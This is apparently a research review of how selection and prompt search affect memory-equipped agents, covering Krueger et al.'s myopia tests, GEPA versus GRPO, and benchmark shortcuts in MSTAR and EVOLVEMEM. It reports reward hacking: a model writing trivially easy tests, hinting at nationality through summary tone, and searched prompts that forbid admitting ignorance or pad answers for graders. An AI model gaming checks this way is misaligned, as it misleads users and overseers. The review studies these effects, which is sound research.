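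Developers can train networks on one objective with gradient descent and select them by their ranking on another. Jaderberg and colleagues present this as an advantage, since developers often care about a measure they can't differentiate.

One of their results already involved memory. On a maze level where the agent had to remember the location of a goal, the outer loop gradually raised the unroll length, which is the number of steps over which each gradient update can pass credit back. This let the network learn to use its internal memory. Selection lengthened the learner's horizon because a longer horizon scored better, but it didn't override an intended limit, since nobody had meant the agent to be myopic.

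### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

In the reinforcement-learning test, a learner chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it chose on the step before:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step. But having cooperated on the previous step adds a full point to the current one, so a constant cooperator earns 0 per step and a constant defector earns −1/2.

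The policy has one parameter, which sets c, the probability of cooperating. REINFORCE trains it with a discount factor of 0, which removes all later rewards from the update. The intended behaviour is to defect, and a learner that mostly cooperates fails the test.

If c stays constant, the average reward per step is c for the last move, minus c/2 for the present one, minus 1/2:

average reward = (c − 1)/2

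Raising c by 0.1 therefore lowers the expected reward on the current step by 0.05 and raises it on the next step by 0.1. REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0 accounts only for the decrease. Within a single learner's run, the covariance between cooperating and the reward on that step is −c(1 − c)/2, so the update lowers c. Across a population of learners, the covariance between c and average reward is half the variance of c, which is positive, so selection raises c.

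The two covariances have opposite signs because present and previous choices are correlated across learners but not within a run. The learners that cooperate now are mostly those that cooperated last time, and they receive the extra point.

### Larger populations and shorter intervals

Learners without an outer loop passed the test, since cooperation almost never persisted. Learners often failed when population-based training was the outer loop, tuning their learning rates and ranking them by their reward on the last step of each interval. Failure was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

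Krueger and colleagues explain the effect of population size by saying that a large population contains more extreme learners. The starting policies come from a normal distribution, under which the most cooperative of 10 learners typically starts with c at about 0.82, and the most cooperative of 1,000 at about 0.96. The outer loop can then copy that outlier across the population.

Shorter intervals between selection steps give gradient training less time to reduce cooperation. With a learning rate of 0.1, a learner that starts at c = 0.5 would fall to about 0.47 after 10 average updates and to about 0.25 after 100, so selection every 10 steps has a much smaller drop to reverse.

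The most surprising failures came when selection followed every single step. The outer loop then has no longer a view than the inner learner. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five constant cooperators, no gradient training, and one learner that suddenly starts to defect. They describe the first two steps, and the rest of this table follows from the payoffs:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Selection after the step |
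|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 1 over 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 2 over 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 2 |

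Learner 2 stays at −1 for one more step, and then all the learners are back at 0. Each defector gains once from the earlier cooperation and then loses from its own defection.

Copying transfers a learner's policy but not its history of moves. In step 2, learner 2 has learner 1's policy but earns 1/2 because the last move in its own environment was to cooperate.

The example is easier because it starts from cooperation. A lone cooperator among constant defectors would earn −1 on its first step, and an outer loop that selects after every step would replace it immediately. If the loop selected after every two steps, the cooperator would score 0 while the others scored −1/2, and it would spread. So one-step selection is better at preserving cooperation than at starting it. In the experiments, the initial policies were mixed, so selection didn't have to start cooperation from nothing.

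### A longer time scale, or a correlation with the past

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The outer loop may work on a longer time scale than the inner learner, so its score includes later rewards. Or it may exploit the correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in the better state when the outer loop scores it. They ran one control for each mechanism.

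To test the longer time scale, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE. This outer loop adjusted the policy to raise the total reward over the last T steps, while the inner REINFORCE still had a discount factor of 0. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. An outer loop that adds up rewards over several steps can therefore override a short-sighted learner without copying between learners.

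The test of the correlation used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set its discount factor to 0 and had it choose at random 10% of the time. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the estimates would settle at 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect.

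But the previous move usually matches the present one, so the learner usually gets 0 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting. An occasional random defection during a cooperative run earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the learner defects repeatedly, earning −1/2 each time, and the estimate falls until the learner cooperates again.

In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time, with its estimates for cooperating and defecting both near −0.07. In the others it settled on defecting, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Cooperation also persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues had set the initial state to "cooperated" and given the learner one invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2. Without such a start, it always defected.

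The controls show that either mechanism alone can produce non-myopic behaviour, but not how much each contributed when the outer loop was population-based training. The exception is an interval of one step, where the longer time scale can't explain the behaviour.

### Predictions and news recommendations

Krueger and colleagues built a similar test for supervised learning. The learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best predictions for the current step are 0 and 0. But if its prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step, which makes it perfectly predictable.

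Making the second prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but reduces the expected error on the next step by the first number's usual variance. If that variance were 1, the total error per step would fall from 2 to about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent didn't produce this behaviour, because each update only pulls the second prediction back towards zero. Population-based training with a large population often did.

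Their third experiment simulated a news site with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. At each step one reader arrives, and a small neural network chooses the top article. The reader clicks on something according to their interests. Readers of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article, and their interest in its topic grows. Each of 20 recommenders had its own copy of the site. Every 10 steps, the outer loop selected networks by prediction accuracy and copied them, without changing any hyperparameters.

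Accuracy rose faster with selection. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and their interests ended up further from where they started. The sites typically had only one type of reader after a few hundred steps.

Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy, because a more accurate recommender might change its readers more even without selection. Below 60% accuracy, the recommenders under selection had changed their readers less than the others had, and above 60% they had changed them more. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

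The simulation is weaker evidence than the two small tests. Its rules guarantee that recommendations change readers, as Krueger and colleagues stress, so it can show only that selection increases the change. The pattern also depended on readers arriving or leaving faster than their interests changed, and on a nearly even mix of readers at the start. The simulation also lacks a control that separates the two mechanisms, which the REINFORCE and Q-learning runs provided for the dilemma.

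### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, in which they ran several copies of the environment and moved every learner to a different copy after each step. If there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

With the rotation, the extra point for cooperating in the dilemma goes to whichever learner arrives next. A learner that cooperates loses half a point and gets nothing back, so it scores half a point less than a defector that follows the same predecessor, and its rank falls. Both the longer time scale and the correlation depend on a learner inheriting the results of its own actions, which the rotation prevents.

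Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level of learners without an outer loop, and the supervised test gave a similar result. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method didn't work on the simulated news site. With selection, it made no clear difference to how fast or how far readers changed, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this case because the sites become different from one another. A recommender that suits one site's readers may be wrong for the next site's, whereas every copy of the dilemma has the same payoffs. Memory stores also come to differ, so rotating them between candidates could cause the same problem.

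### From the last move to the memory store

In a memory search, the memory store carries the effect of an earlier choice into a later score, as the previous move does in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, saving a dentist's appointment uses a few tokens in session 1 but doesn't improve the score until session 9.

The comparison with *MemEvolve*, the search over memory programs for web-research agents, looks like this:

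| | Dilemma with population-based training | MemEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What carries a choice forward | The last move | The memory store |
| Immediate cost of the useful choice | Half a point | Some tokens and time |
| Inner loop | Gradient training towards defecting | A fixed model filling its store |
| What selection passes on | Policy weights and learning rates | Memory code |
| State at the start of a round | Whatever the last round left | An empty store |
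| Main score | Reward on the last step | Success over 60 tasks |
| Size of the contest | 10 to 1,000 learners | Three new designs a round |

The empty store removes one way for selection to favour useful writes. In the dilemma, one-step selection could favour cooperators only because each environment kept running between rounds, so the last move carried over into the next round. If MemEvolve scored each design on a single task, every design would start that task with an empty store, and nothing it wrote could affect its score.

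MemEvolve keeps the longer time scale because it runs each design through all 60 tasks before selection, which gives early memory entries time to help in later tasks.

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, studied ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots and found that short rounds, with frequent selection, can make population-based training greedy. Lowering the learning rate often brings a quick gain, so selection keeps lowering it until the learners can no longer find better solutions. Over long runs, the method can perform worse than a random search with no selection.

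The benefits arrive at very different times in the two experiments, which would explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that shorter intervals produced more cooperation. In the dilemma, cooperation is rewarded on the very next step. With the simulated robots, a high learning rate may improve performance only after many millions of steps, and the usual selection interval was one million. Doulazmi and colleagues responded by splitting the population into groups that undergo selection at different intervals, the slowest after every 50 million steps. This matters for memory search because an outer loop doesn't always select for long-term benefits.

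Some memory systems, such as MemScope, do keep their stores when the policy changes. Selecting on a short stretch of sessions can then also pick up the correlation, because a policy that has written good notes for months will have a good store when scoring begins. But a new policy can also get credit for its predecessor's entries, as learner 2 benefited from its old policy's cooperation in step 2 of the five-learner example.

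The memory searches also differ from the dilemma in keeping the model's weights fixed, so gradient training doesn't erode the selected behaviour between rounds, and the useful choice gives up much less than half a point. But a contest among three designs contains few outliers, and in the dilemma, small populations produced far less cooperation. A proposer that reads logs of failed tasks could make up for the small number of designs, but the 2020 experiments had nothing like one.

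For these reasons, the experiments give only limited support to the claim that selection on multi-session scores can undo myopic training in an agent with memory. Experiments on a learner with a single adjustable number can't show how strong the effect would be in a language model.

### Related work with language-model agents

A non-exhaustive search found no replications or extensions from 2025 or 2026, with either language models or simpler learners. Several recent projects include part of the experiment.

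In the closest experiment, *Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts that help an agent improve over repeated attempts at a task. An inner loop gives the agent three or six attempts. Between attempts, a second model reads what happened and rewrites the agent's instructions. The outer loop searches over the second model's prompt for rewriting instructions, and keeps a new version only if it does better on a set of validation tasks. The environment resets after each attempt, so lessons carry over only through the rewritten instructions, much as they would through a memory store.

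The score gives attempt k a weight of k. With six attempts, a loss on the second can be offset by a gain one third as large on the sixth, so the outer loop can favour a prompt that makes the system give up points early to learn something useful. On three text games not used in the search, the system scored 0.414 with the selected prompt and 0.286 with an unoptimized one. However, Lou and colleagues built the system to improve later attempts, so the outer loop had no short-sighted learner to override.

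*AutoMem* (2026) describes an outer loop that revises an agent's memory code and prompts after reading complete episodes. This longer time scale is deliberate, because a memory mistake at step 50 may not show until much later. In the game NetHack, for instance, the agent's map file had filled with thousands of duplicate entries that made the useful ones hard to find, and the outer loop introduced a format that removed the duplicates.

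*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) studies how agents that keep learning from their own experience can change in unwanted ways. In one version, an agent starts out following its rules but drifts away from them as breaking them repeatedly earns high reward. In another, agents imitate each other's rule-breaking. Imitating a successful agent resembles copying a top learner, but the paper doesn't test whether selection can undo myopic training.

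The myopic half of the experiment has been done with language models. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks and rewarded each step separately. In one task, the model writes test cases for a program and then writes code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the first step for success on the second, and the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. With myopic training, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on high-quality tests that it hadn't seen.

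Myopic training stopped working when information about later results leaked into the first step's reward. In a loan task, the model summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decides whether to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though the training was still myopic.

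An outer loop could supply the same information another way. Farquhar and colleagues chose training settings that worked for both methods and did not tune them to maximize any particular quantity. They also report that the myopic models tried overly simple tests during training but didn't learn to use them, so selection would have had some variation to act on. To extend the 2020 result to language models, a researcher could train a population of myopic models, repeatedly copy those with the highest total reward over those with the lowest, and check whether the overly simple tests return.

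## Measured comparisons of search and gradient training

The 2020 experiments show that selection can override a short-sighted learner, but they used learners far simpler than a language model. Measuring how strongly search and gradient training each affect a language model requires experiments that improve the same model both ways. Several such experiments exist, but few involve memory across sessions, and they report scores far more often than changes in the model's behaviour.

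### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues applied their prompt search, GEPA, and the reinforcement-learning method GRPO to the same model, Qwen3 8B, on six tasks. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each task:

| | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (fact checking) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
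| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

HotpotQA and HoVer account for more than nine tenths of GEPA's average lead. Both tasks require searching for documents in several steps, and a better instruction for writing the next search query helps a great deal. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA in 24,000 runs, so its training may have gone badly on that task. The training used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, though Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result from training all the weights. On AIME, where a page of instructions is presumably less useful, GRPO gained more than twice as much as GEPA.

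The claim of "35 times fewer runs" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 of its 3,593 budgeted runs. GRPO's full budget was between 3 and 13 times as many runs as GEPA's. Most of GEPA's runs only scored candidates. It reached its best prompts after 79 to 737 training runs, which are the runs the proposer reads.

Run counts also don't measure what the proposer already knows. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes GEPA and reinforcement learning on the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. GEPA can score at most 1,000 answers in a whole search, while reinforcement learning uses 1,024 in a single batch on two of the three tasks. But GEPA's proposers are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, all much stronger than the model whose prompt they rewrite, and reinforcement learning gets no help from a stronger model.

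GEPA's prompts also work on other models. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose by 9.0 points when Agrawal and colleagues gave it prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, and by 12.2 points with prompts that GEPA had written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This fits the prediction that search finds broad rules, since wording tuned to one model's quirks shouldn't help another nearly as much.

Later results are more mixed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses work by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive and GRPO did better on some tasks. It also cites a study of loopholes by Liu et al. (not the EVOLVEMEM paper) in which reinforcement learning did better. In *p1* (2026), GEPA barely improved on the starting model when the training problems were varied reasoning tasks, but did well on IFBench, whose problems are more alike. A memory benchmark may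 be closer to IFBench, because a single rule about dates applies to hundreds of questions.

GEPA found no instruction better than the original in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), with a budget of about 8,000 scored answers. The aim was to make Qwen3-8B endorse what a user had done in the cases where a human respondent did. This aim may be hard to state as a rule because the right response depends on the details of each case. If so, prompt search would also work poorly for selecting memory entries when the choice depends on fine judgments about individual users.

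Even a real gain may have little to do with the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to give only the final answer and to write exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into exact matches. Token F1 on LoCoMo is similarly sensitive to wording, so a memory search could raise its score this way without changing any memory entries.

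### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies, which add random noise to a model's weights and score the result, offer a cleaner comparison with gradient training than prompt search does, because they also change the weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first successful use of the method on all the weights of language models with billions of parameters.

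Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, then compared it with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained a separate copy on each of four tasks, with 200 training questions per task, and measured accuracy in percent:

| | Before | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 rounds | Evolution strategies, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
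| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

Each round of evolution strategies tests 30 noisy copies of the model on all 200 questions, so 100 rounds use 600,000 answers, about 19 times the 32,000 implied by the GRPO settings. GEPA needed fewer runs than GRPO, probably because its proposer reads what happened in each run, although all three methods can work from a single score per run.

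Hoy and colleagues also trained one model on the four tasks in turn, using 100 rounds of evolution strategies per task, and tested it on two benchmarks not used in training. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, evolution strategies lowered the model's score by 3.7 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.8. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, evolution strategies raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3. In a single run with a Llama model, accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.4% to 20.3% as training with evolution strategies moved on to the other tasks. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

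The weights moved very different distances. After the four tasks, the model trained by evolution strategies was 94 times as far from its starting point as the one trained by GRPO. Hoy and colleagues explain almost all of this as a random walk. Most directions in weight space have no effect on the score, so nothing corrects the noise that the method adds along them. The expected squared distance is then

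α²Td/N

where α is the step size, T the number of rounds, d the number of weights and N the number of noisy copies. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights, this gives 7,500, or a distance of about 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3. After all four tasks the formula gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.0.

The distance a method moves a model's weights is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the score influenced the change. A memory manager trained by evolution strategies could write quite different notes from one trained by GRPO, even if none of the differences improved the score. Prompt search avoids this drift because it doesn't change the weights, but a prompt can pick up useless lines that were added along with a useful one.

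The size of the side effects is still uncertain. Hoy and colleagues measured how much training on one task changed the model's output on the other tasks, relative to the change on the trained task. This ratio averaged 0.53 for evolution strategies and 0.23 for GRPO, but it varied widely across three repeats. Earlier findings also conflict. Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies kept the model's output closer to the original than GRPO did, whereas Abdi and colleagues found substantial forgetting in smaller models.

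### Trained and searched memory systems

The published results on memory itself don't yet allow a fair comparison of search and gradient training. In their EVOLVEMEM paper, Liu and colleagues mention Memory-R1 and another memory system trained with GRPO, but they test neither. Pan and colleagues compare MSTAR with ten alternatives, none of which uses gradient training to decide what to save.

*NanoMem* (Zhu, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, presents a recent trained system of the same name. When a session ends, the system does little beyond converting relative dates with a fixed rule, so "three weeks from today" in the dentist example would become 29 May without any learning. When a question arrives, one model breaks it into search cues, and a second, the Synthesizer, extracts dated events from the retrieved sessions. The Synthesizer also checks whether the evidence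 is sufficient. If it isn't, the system uses the events found so far to search again.

In NanoMem, GRPO trains only the Synthesizer. The reward covers correct answers, correct decisions about when to stop, short evidence and valid formatting. NanoMem beat the strongest earlier system by 12.5 percentage points on LoCoMo and 11.8 on LongMemEval. Training raised accuracy and shortened the returned evidence by 59.5% on LoCoMo and 66.3% on LongMemEval.

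This memory system is trained by gradient, but the training puts no cross-session pressure on its writes. The trained part affects how the system answers the current question, and a fixed rule prepares what it reads. EVOLVEMEM's search also works mostly on reading. To know whether a system was pushed to write for later sessions, a developer has to check which part the training or search could change.

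The scores of the three systems don't line up:

| | EVOLVEMEM | MSTAR | NanoMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Search over settings | Search over programs | GRPO |
| Answering model | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Mini | Differs between the systems compared |
| LoCoMo questions | All 1,986, with no separate set for the search | 100 held-out questions, none adversarial | Questions about held-out conversations |
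| Measure | Token F1 | Token F1, and correctness judged by a model | Correctness judged by a model |
| Result | 0.543 | 0.459 and 0.610 | 12.5 points above the best rival |

The choice of measure alone changes the scores considerably. MSTAR's answers score 0.459 by token F1, but 61% are correct when graded by GPT-5.4 Mini. Mem0 gets 0.373 and 54% on the same questions. The data splits also differ. MSTAR's search uses other questions about the same ten conversations, while Zhu keeps whole conversations out of training. Pan and colleagues tested the LoCoMo program on only 20 LongMemEval questions, again with token F1, so MSTAR and NanoMem can't be compared on that benchmark either.

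The closest thing to a matched comparison is between two searches, MemEvolve and MSTAR. Pan and colleagues ran MemEvolve on LoCoMo with the same agent, coding model and data as MSTAR. It scored 0.204, below the 0.256 scored by the simple chunk-storing program that MSTAR starts from. The gap may overstate MSTAR's advantage, because MemEvolve was built for web research and MSTAR is Pan and colleagues' own system. But the difference between two searches over memory code can evidently be larger than many published differences between methods.

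### What the coding model knew before the search

A good proposer can write a decent memory program without any search, so a fair estimate of selection's effect has to subtract what the proposer achieves alone. The five LoCoMo programs that MSTAR's coding model wrote in a single attempt averaged 0.227, slightly below the chunk-storing program's score, and the one that did best on validation questions scored 0.297 on the test. The evolved program scored 0.459, and Pan and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from search.

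That seems right for the search as a whole, but selection may not account for most of the gain. During the search, the coding model also reads failed questions and uses its prior knowledge to interpret them. Shuffling the scores while leaving the logs of failed questions intact, as in the control run for the Price equation, would separate the effect of selection from the effect of this interpretation. Pan and colleagues don't report such a test.

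They did change or remove parts of the search one at a time, which researchers call ablation. They compare the results with 0.459, but that was the second-best of five complete runs. The average of 0.421 is a fairer reference:

| Change to MSTAR | Token F1 | Drop from 0.421 |
|---|---|---|
| Always builds on the best program | 0.381 | 0.040 |
| Only the code can change | 0.353 | 0.068 |
| One line of programs instead of a pool | 0.318 | 0.103 |
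| Only the instructions can change | 0.256 | 0.165 |

Pan and colleagues give only one score for each change, and the standard deviation across the five runs was 0.042, so the first drop could easily be due to chance, and the second might be too.

Searching over instructions alone gives the same score as the chunk-storing program, which ignores the entry the agent fills in. The search may have returned that program unchanged because no rewrite beat it on the validation questions. However, GEPA scored 0.300 with a searchable store, which suggests that better prompts could still have helped with queries and answers. The ablation therefore shows that code matters a lot in MSTAR, but it doesn't separate the effect of better entries from that of better retrieval.

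A higher score after a memory search doesn't show that the agent writes better notes, even when the search was free to change them. The household game ALFWorld gives stronger evidence for this caution. In rooms the agent hadn't seen before, it completed 31 of 42 tasks with no memory, 37 with MSTAR's program, and 36 with a GEPA prompt and no memory store. Fixed advice on how to play was therefore enough to produce nearly the whole improvement. In familiar rooms, the agent did slightly better with the GEPA prompt than with MSTAR, completing 36 of 50 tasks against 35.

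### EVOLVEMEM with parts removed

EVOLVEMEM's ablations are harder to interpret. The full system scores 54.3 on LoCoMo, and the version with everything disabled scores 30.5. Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time:

| Removed | F1 (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control when extracting entries | 31.08 | 23.22 |
| Search by meaning | 43.98 | 10.32 |
| Diagnosis, replaced with random changes | 44.67 | 9.63 |
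| Keyword search | 47.43 | 6.87 |
| Entity swap | 51.20 | 3.10 |
| Splitting questions into parts | 51.46 | 2.84 |
| Search by names and places | 51.97 | 2.33 |
| Self-evolution | 52.27 | 2.03 |
| Second check on answers | 52.47 | 1.83 |

These drops add up to 62 points, but the full system gains only 23.8 over the baseline. The components depend on each other, so a component's drop doesn't measure its share of the total gain.

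It is unclear what removing self-evolution means. Liu and colleagues write that they removed each component and reran the evolution procedure, which makes no sense when the component is the evolution procedure itself. Neither the main text nor the appendices on methods and implementation define the self-evolution row. Most likely, they left all the finished components on, including the ones the search had discovered, and used default settings without further tuning. If so, the tuning adds about two points, and most of the gain comes from having the components at all.

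This reading would also explain how random changes could do so much worse than no search. Random changes might never switch on the right components, while the version without self-evolution would have them from the start. But it would not settle how valuable the search was for finding those components, since an engineer might have added them by hand in an afternoon.

The largest drop in score comes from removing quality control over what EVOLVEMEM saves. Without it, failed extractions aren't retried, long passages overflow the model's context, and nothing checks the entries for missing facts, so extraction yields only about half as many entries. Liu and colleagues designed these checks themselves, and the search doesn't adjust them, so selection contributes little to the part of the write process that most affects the score.

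### Comparing the entries themselves

None of these comparisons examines how search and gradient training affect what an agent saves. Scores can't show this, because two agents can answer the same share of questions correctly from very different notes, just as Hoy and colleagues' models reached similar accuracy with very different weights.

An experiment could compare prompt search and gradient training directly. Qwen3 8B would be a reasonable choice for the model that writes the notes, since researchers have already run both GEPA and GRPO on it. LongMemEval would be a better benchmark than LoCoMo because its 500 histories leave plenty for a proper test set. The store, the retrieval code and the answering model would stay fixed, so that only the writing could change. One group of runs would search over the writing prompt with the weights frozen, and another would train the weights with the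 prompt frozen. The model that proposes new prompts should be another copy of Qwen3 8B, because a different model would add knowledge to the search that isn't available in training.

The researchers would save versions throughout both processes and pair a searched version with a trained one whenever their scores on validation questions matched. Both versions in each pair would then take notes on the same unseen histories. For each version, the researchers could count how many of the facts needed later it saved, how long its entries were, how often it converted relative dates, and how many entries contained advice to the later model instead of facts about the user. The rewording test would show how much each score depends on exact phrasing.

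Two runs of GRPO will also produce different notes, so each method would need several repeats. A difference between the methods is meaningful only if it is clearly larger than the difference between repeats of the same method. Running both methods with the store emptied before every question would also help, because notes then can't affect the score. Any habit that still appears must come from the proposer's tendencies or from random drift.

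If the paired versions save much the same things, that would support the view that the two methods apply the same pressure. If the searched version follows a few general rules while the trained one has many small habits that aren't in any prompt, the second view would be more plausible. Repeating the experiment with simulated users who react to the agent would test the third view. If it is right, the notes should then change more with the benchmark than with the method.

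## Shortcuts and overfitting in searched memory systems

A search that strongly optimizes a benchmark score should find ways to raise it that the benchmark's designers didn't intend. Some of these are shortcuts, which raise the score without improving the ability the designers wanted to measure. A search can also overfit by selecting a policy that suits the questions used in the search but does worse on new ones.

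A shortcut can change how an agent answers questions or what it saves to memory beforehand. Both kinds show that the search is optimizing for the benchmark score, but only a shortcut in what the agent saves is evidence that this optimization affects memory writes.

### Phrases copied from the dataset

The most direct shortcut would be for a memory program to read the correct answers from the test software. Pan and colleagues scanned the code of all 157 programs from MSTAR's seven searches for forbidden imports, access to the answers or the scoring code, code that inspects the program calling it, and use of files or the network. They found none. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because the search allowed only eleven named modules, which gave programs little opportunity to take this shortcut.

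They did find phrases copied from the benchmark's own text:

| Task | Copied phrases in the best program | Per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 89 | 8.2 |
| Financial questions | 25 | 5.3 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 23 | 6.8 |
| Medical data | 14 | 2.3 |
| Medical emergencies | 2 | 1.0 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | 0 | 0 |
| LoCoMo | 0 | 0 |

Pan and colleagues told the proposer not to hard-code word lists, but copied phrases appeared in all seven searches within the first six iterations. One LoCoMo candidate contained 81 copied phrases but lost to a program with none, so selection doesn't always favour copying.

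Some of the 89 phrases in the legal program may be harmless. A program that sorts legal questions has to recognize legal terms, and those terms will also appear in the dataset. The scan doesn't distinguish contract-law concepts, which would help with new cases, from the names of particular parties, which would not. It also doesn't distinguish phrases in the code that saves entries from those in the code that retrieves them.

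### Answers that suit the grader

For MSTAR's medical, legal and financial questions, a language model grades each answer against a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, although some criteria deduct points for faults such as verbosity. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these judges tend to prefer long answers, and that the programs their searches found include instructions to write long, detailed ones.

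An agent can follow that instruction without any memory. On the legal questions, an agent with no memory scored 0.431, one with a GEPA prompt and no memory store scored 0.568, and one with MSTAR's program scored 0.660. The corresponding financial scores were 0.269, 0.449 and 0.586. Better instructions alone therefore achieved more than half of MSTAR's gain on both tasks.

Pan and colleagues also had a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, grade the same answers. MSTAR kept its lead over the strongest rival on all four of these tasks, though on the legal questions the lead shrank from 0.092 to 0.043. This makes it less likely that the programs exploited a quirk of one judge, but it doesn't rule out that both judges prefer long answers.

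EVOLVEMEM's search also tailored answers to its scoring metric. In the run with the camping question, the system at one point answered "explored nature, roasted marshmallows, went on a hike". The reference answer was the same except for an "and" before the last item. No user would have noticed the missing word, but it lowered token F1 by 0.06, so the proposer added an answer style that puts an explicit "and" in lists, and the score returned to 1.

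A more serious example involves questions that the agent can't answer. Under token F1, a refusal normally scores 0, while a guess may share a word or two with the reference. Several of the EVOLVEMEM prompts that Liu and colleagues publish forbid answers such as "unknown" or "not specified", including one for inferential questions that they label as discovered by the search. In everyday use, the same instruction would make an assistant invent a time for a dentist's appointment that the user had never mentioned.

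EVOLVEMEM's prompt for adversarial questions also includes an instruction not to refuse. It includes a warning that the question may swap people's names and an instruction to answer from the context anyway. A system that never refuses should nearly always fail the refusal check that EvalScope lists for these questions, yet EVOLVEMEM scored 0.94 on them. Liu and colleagues don't say which reference answers they used.

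Other developers have had trouble scoring the same category. Zep, a memory vendor, left these questions out of its tests because they have no reference answers. The developer of AutoMem, a memory product that shares its name with the NetHack system, found that an evaluator had scored the category at 100% because the answer field was missing. All six systems compared with EVOLVEMEM also scored at least 0.80 on the category with GPT-4o. The high scores may therefore come partly from the scoring method, though the published material doesn't establish this.

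### Questions that the search had already used

The main text of the EVOLVEMEM paper describes no held-out questions. The final F1 is computed on the same questions that the search used to score every configuration, and the proposer read the correct answers to those questions after each round.

Liu and colleagues used the "held-out validation set" of two LoCoMo conversations mentioned in an appendix only to choose default values. The reported score covers all ten conversations in the release. The documentation of the software package, SimpleMem's *Efficient Lifelong Memory for LLM Agents*, gives a command that runs the search on the complete LoCoMo file. It mentions no separate test set, but it does advise users to tune on their own development questions.

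The proposer also had some benchmark-specific help. Liu and colleagues write that it discovered entity swap and answer verification by reading failures, without a "benchmark-specific patch". However, the prompt they publish for it includes rules to switch on entity swap when adversarial questions score badly and verification when too many answers are "unknown". It also describes certain LoCoMo settings as especially worthwhile and includes an instruction to suggest them early. The proposer therefore didn't have to invent these components, though it may have chosen when to use them.

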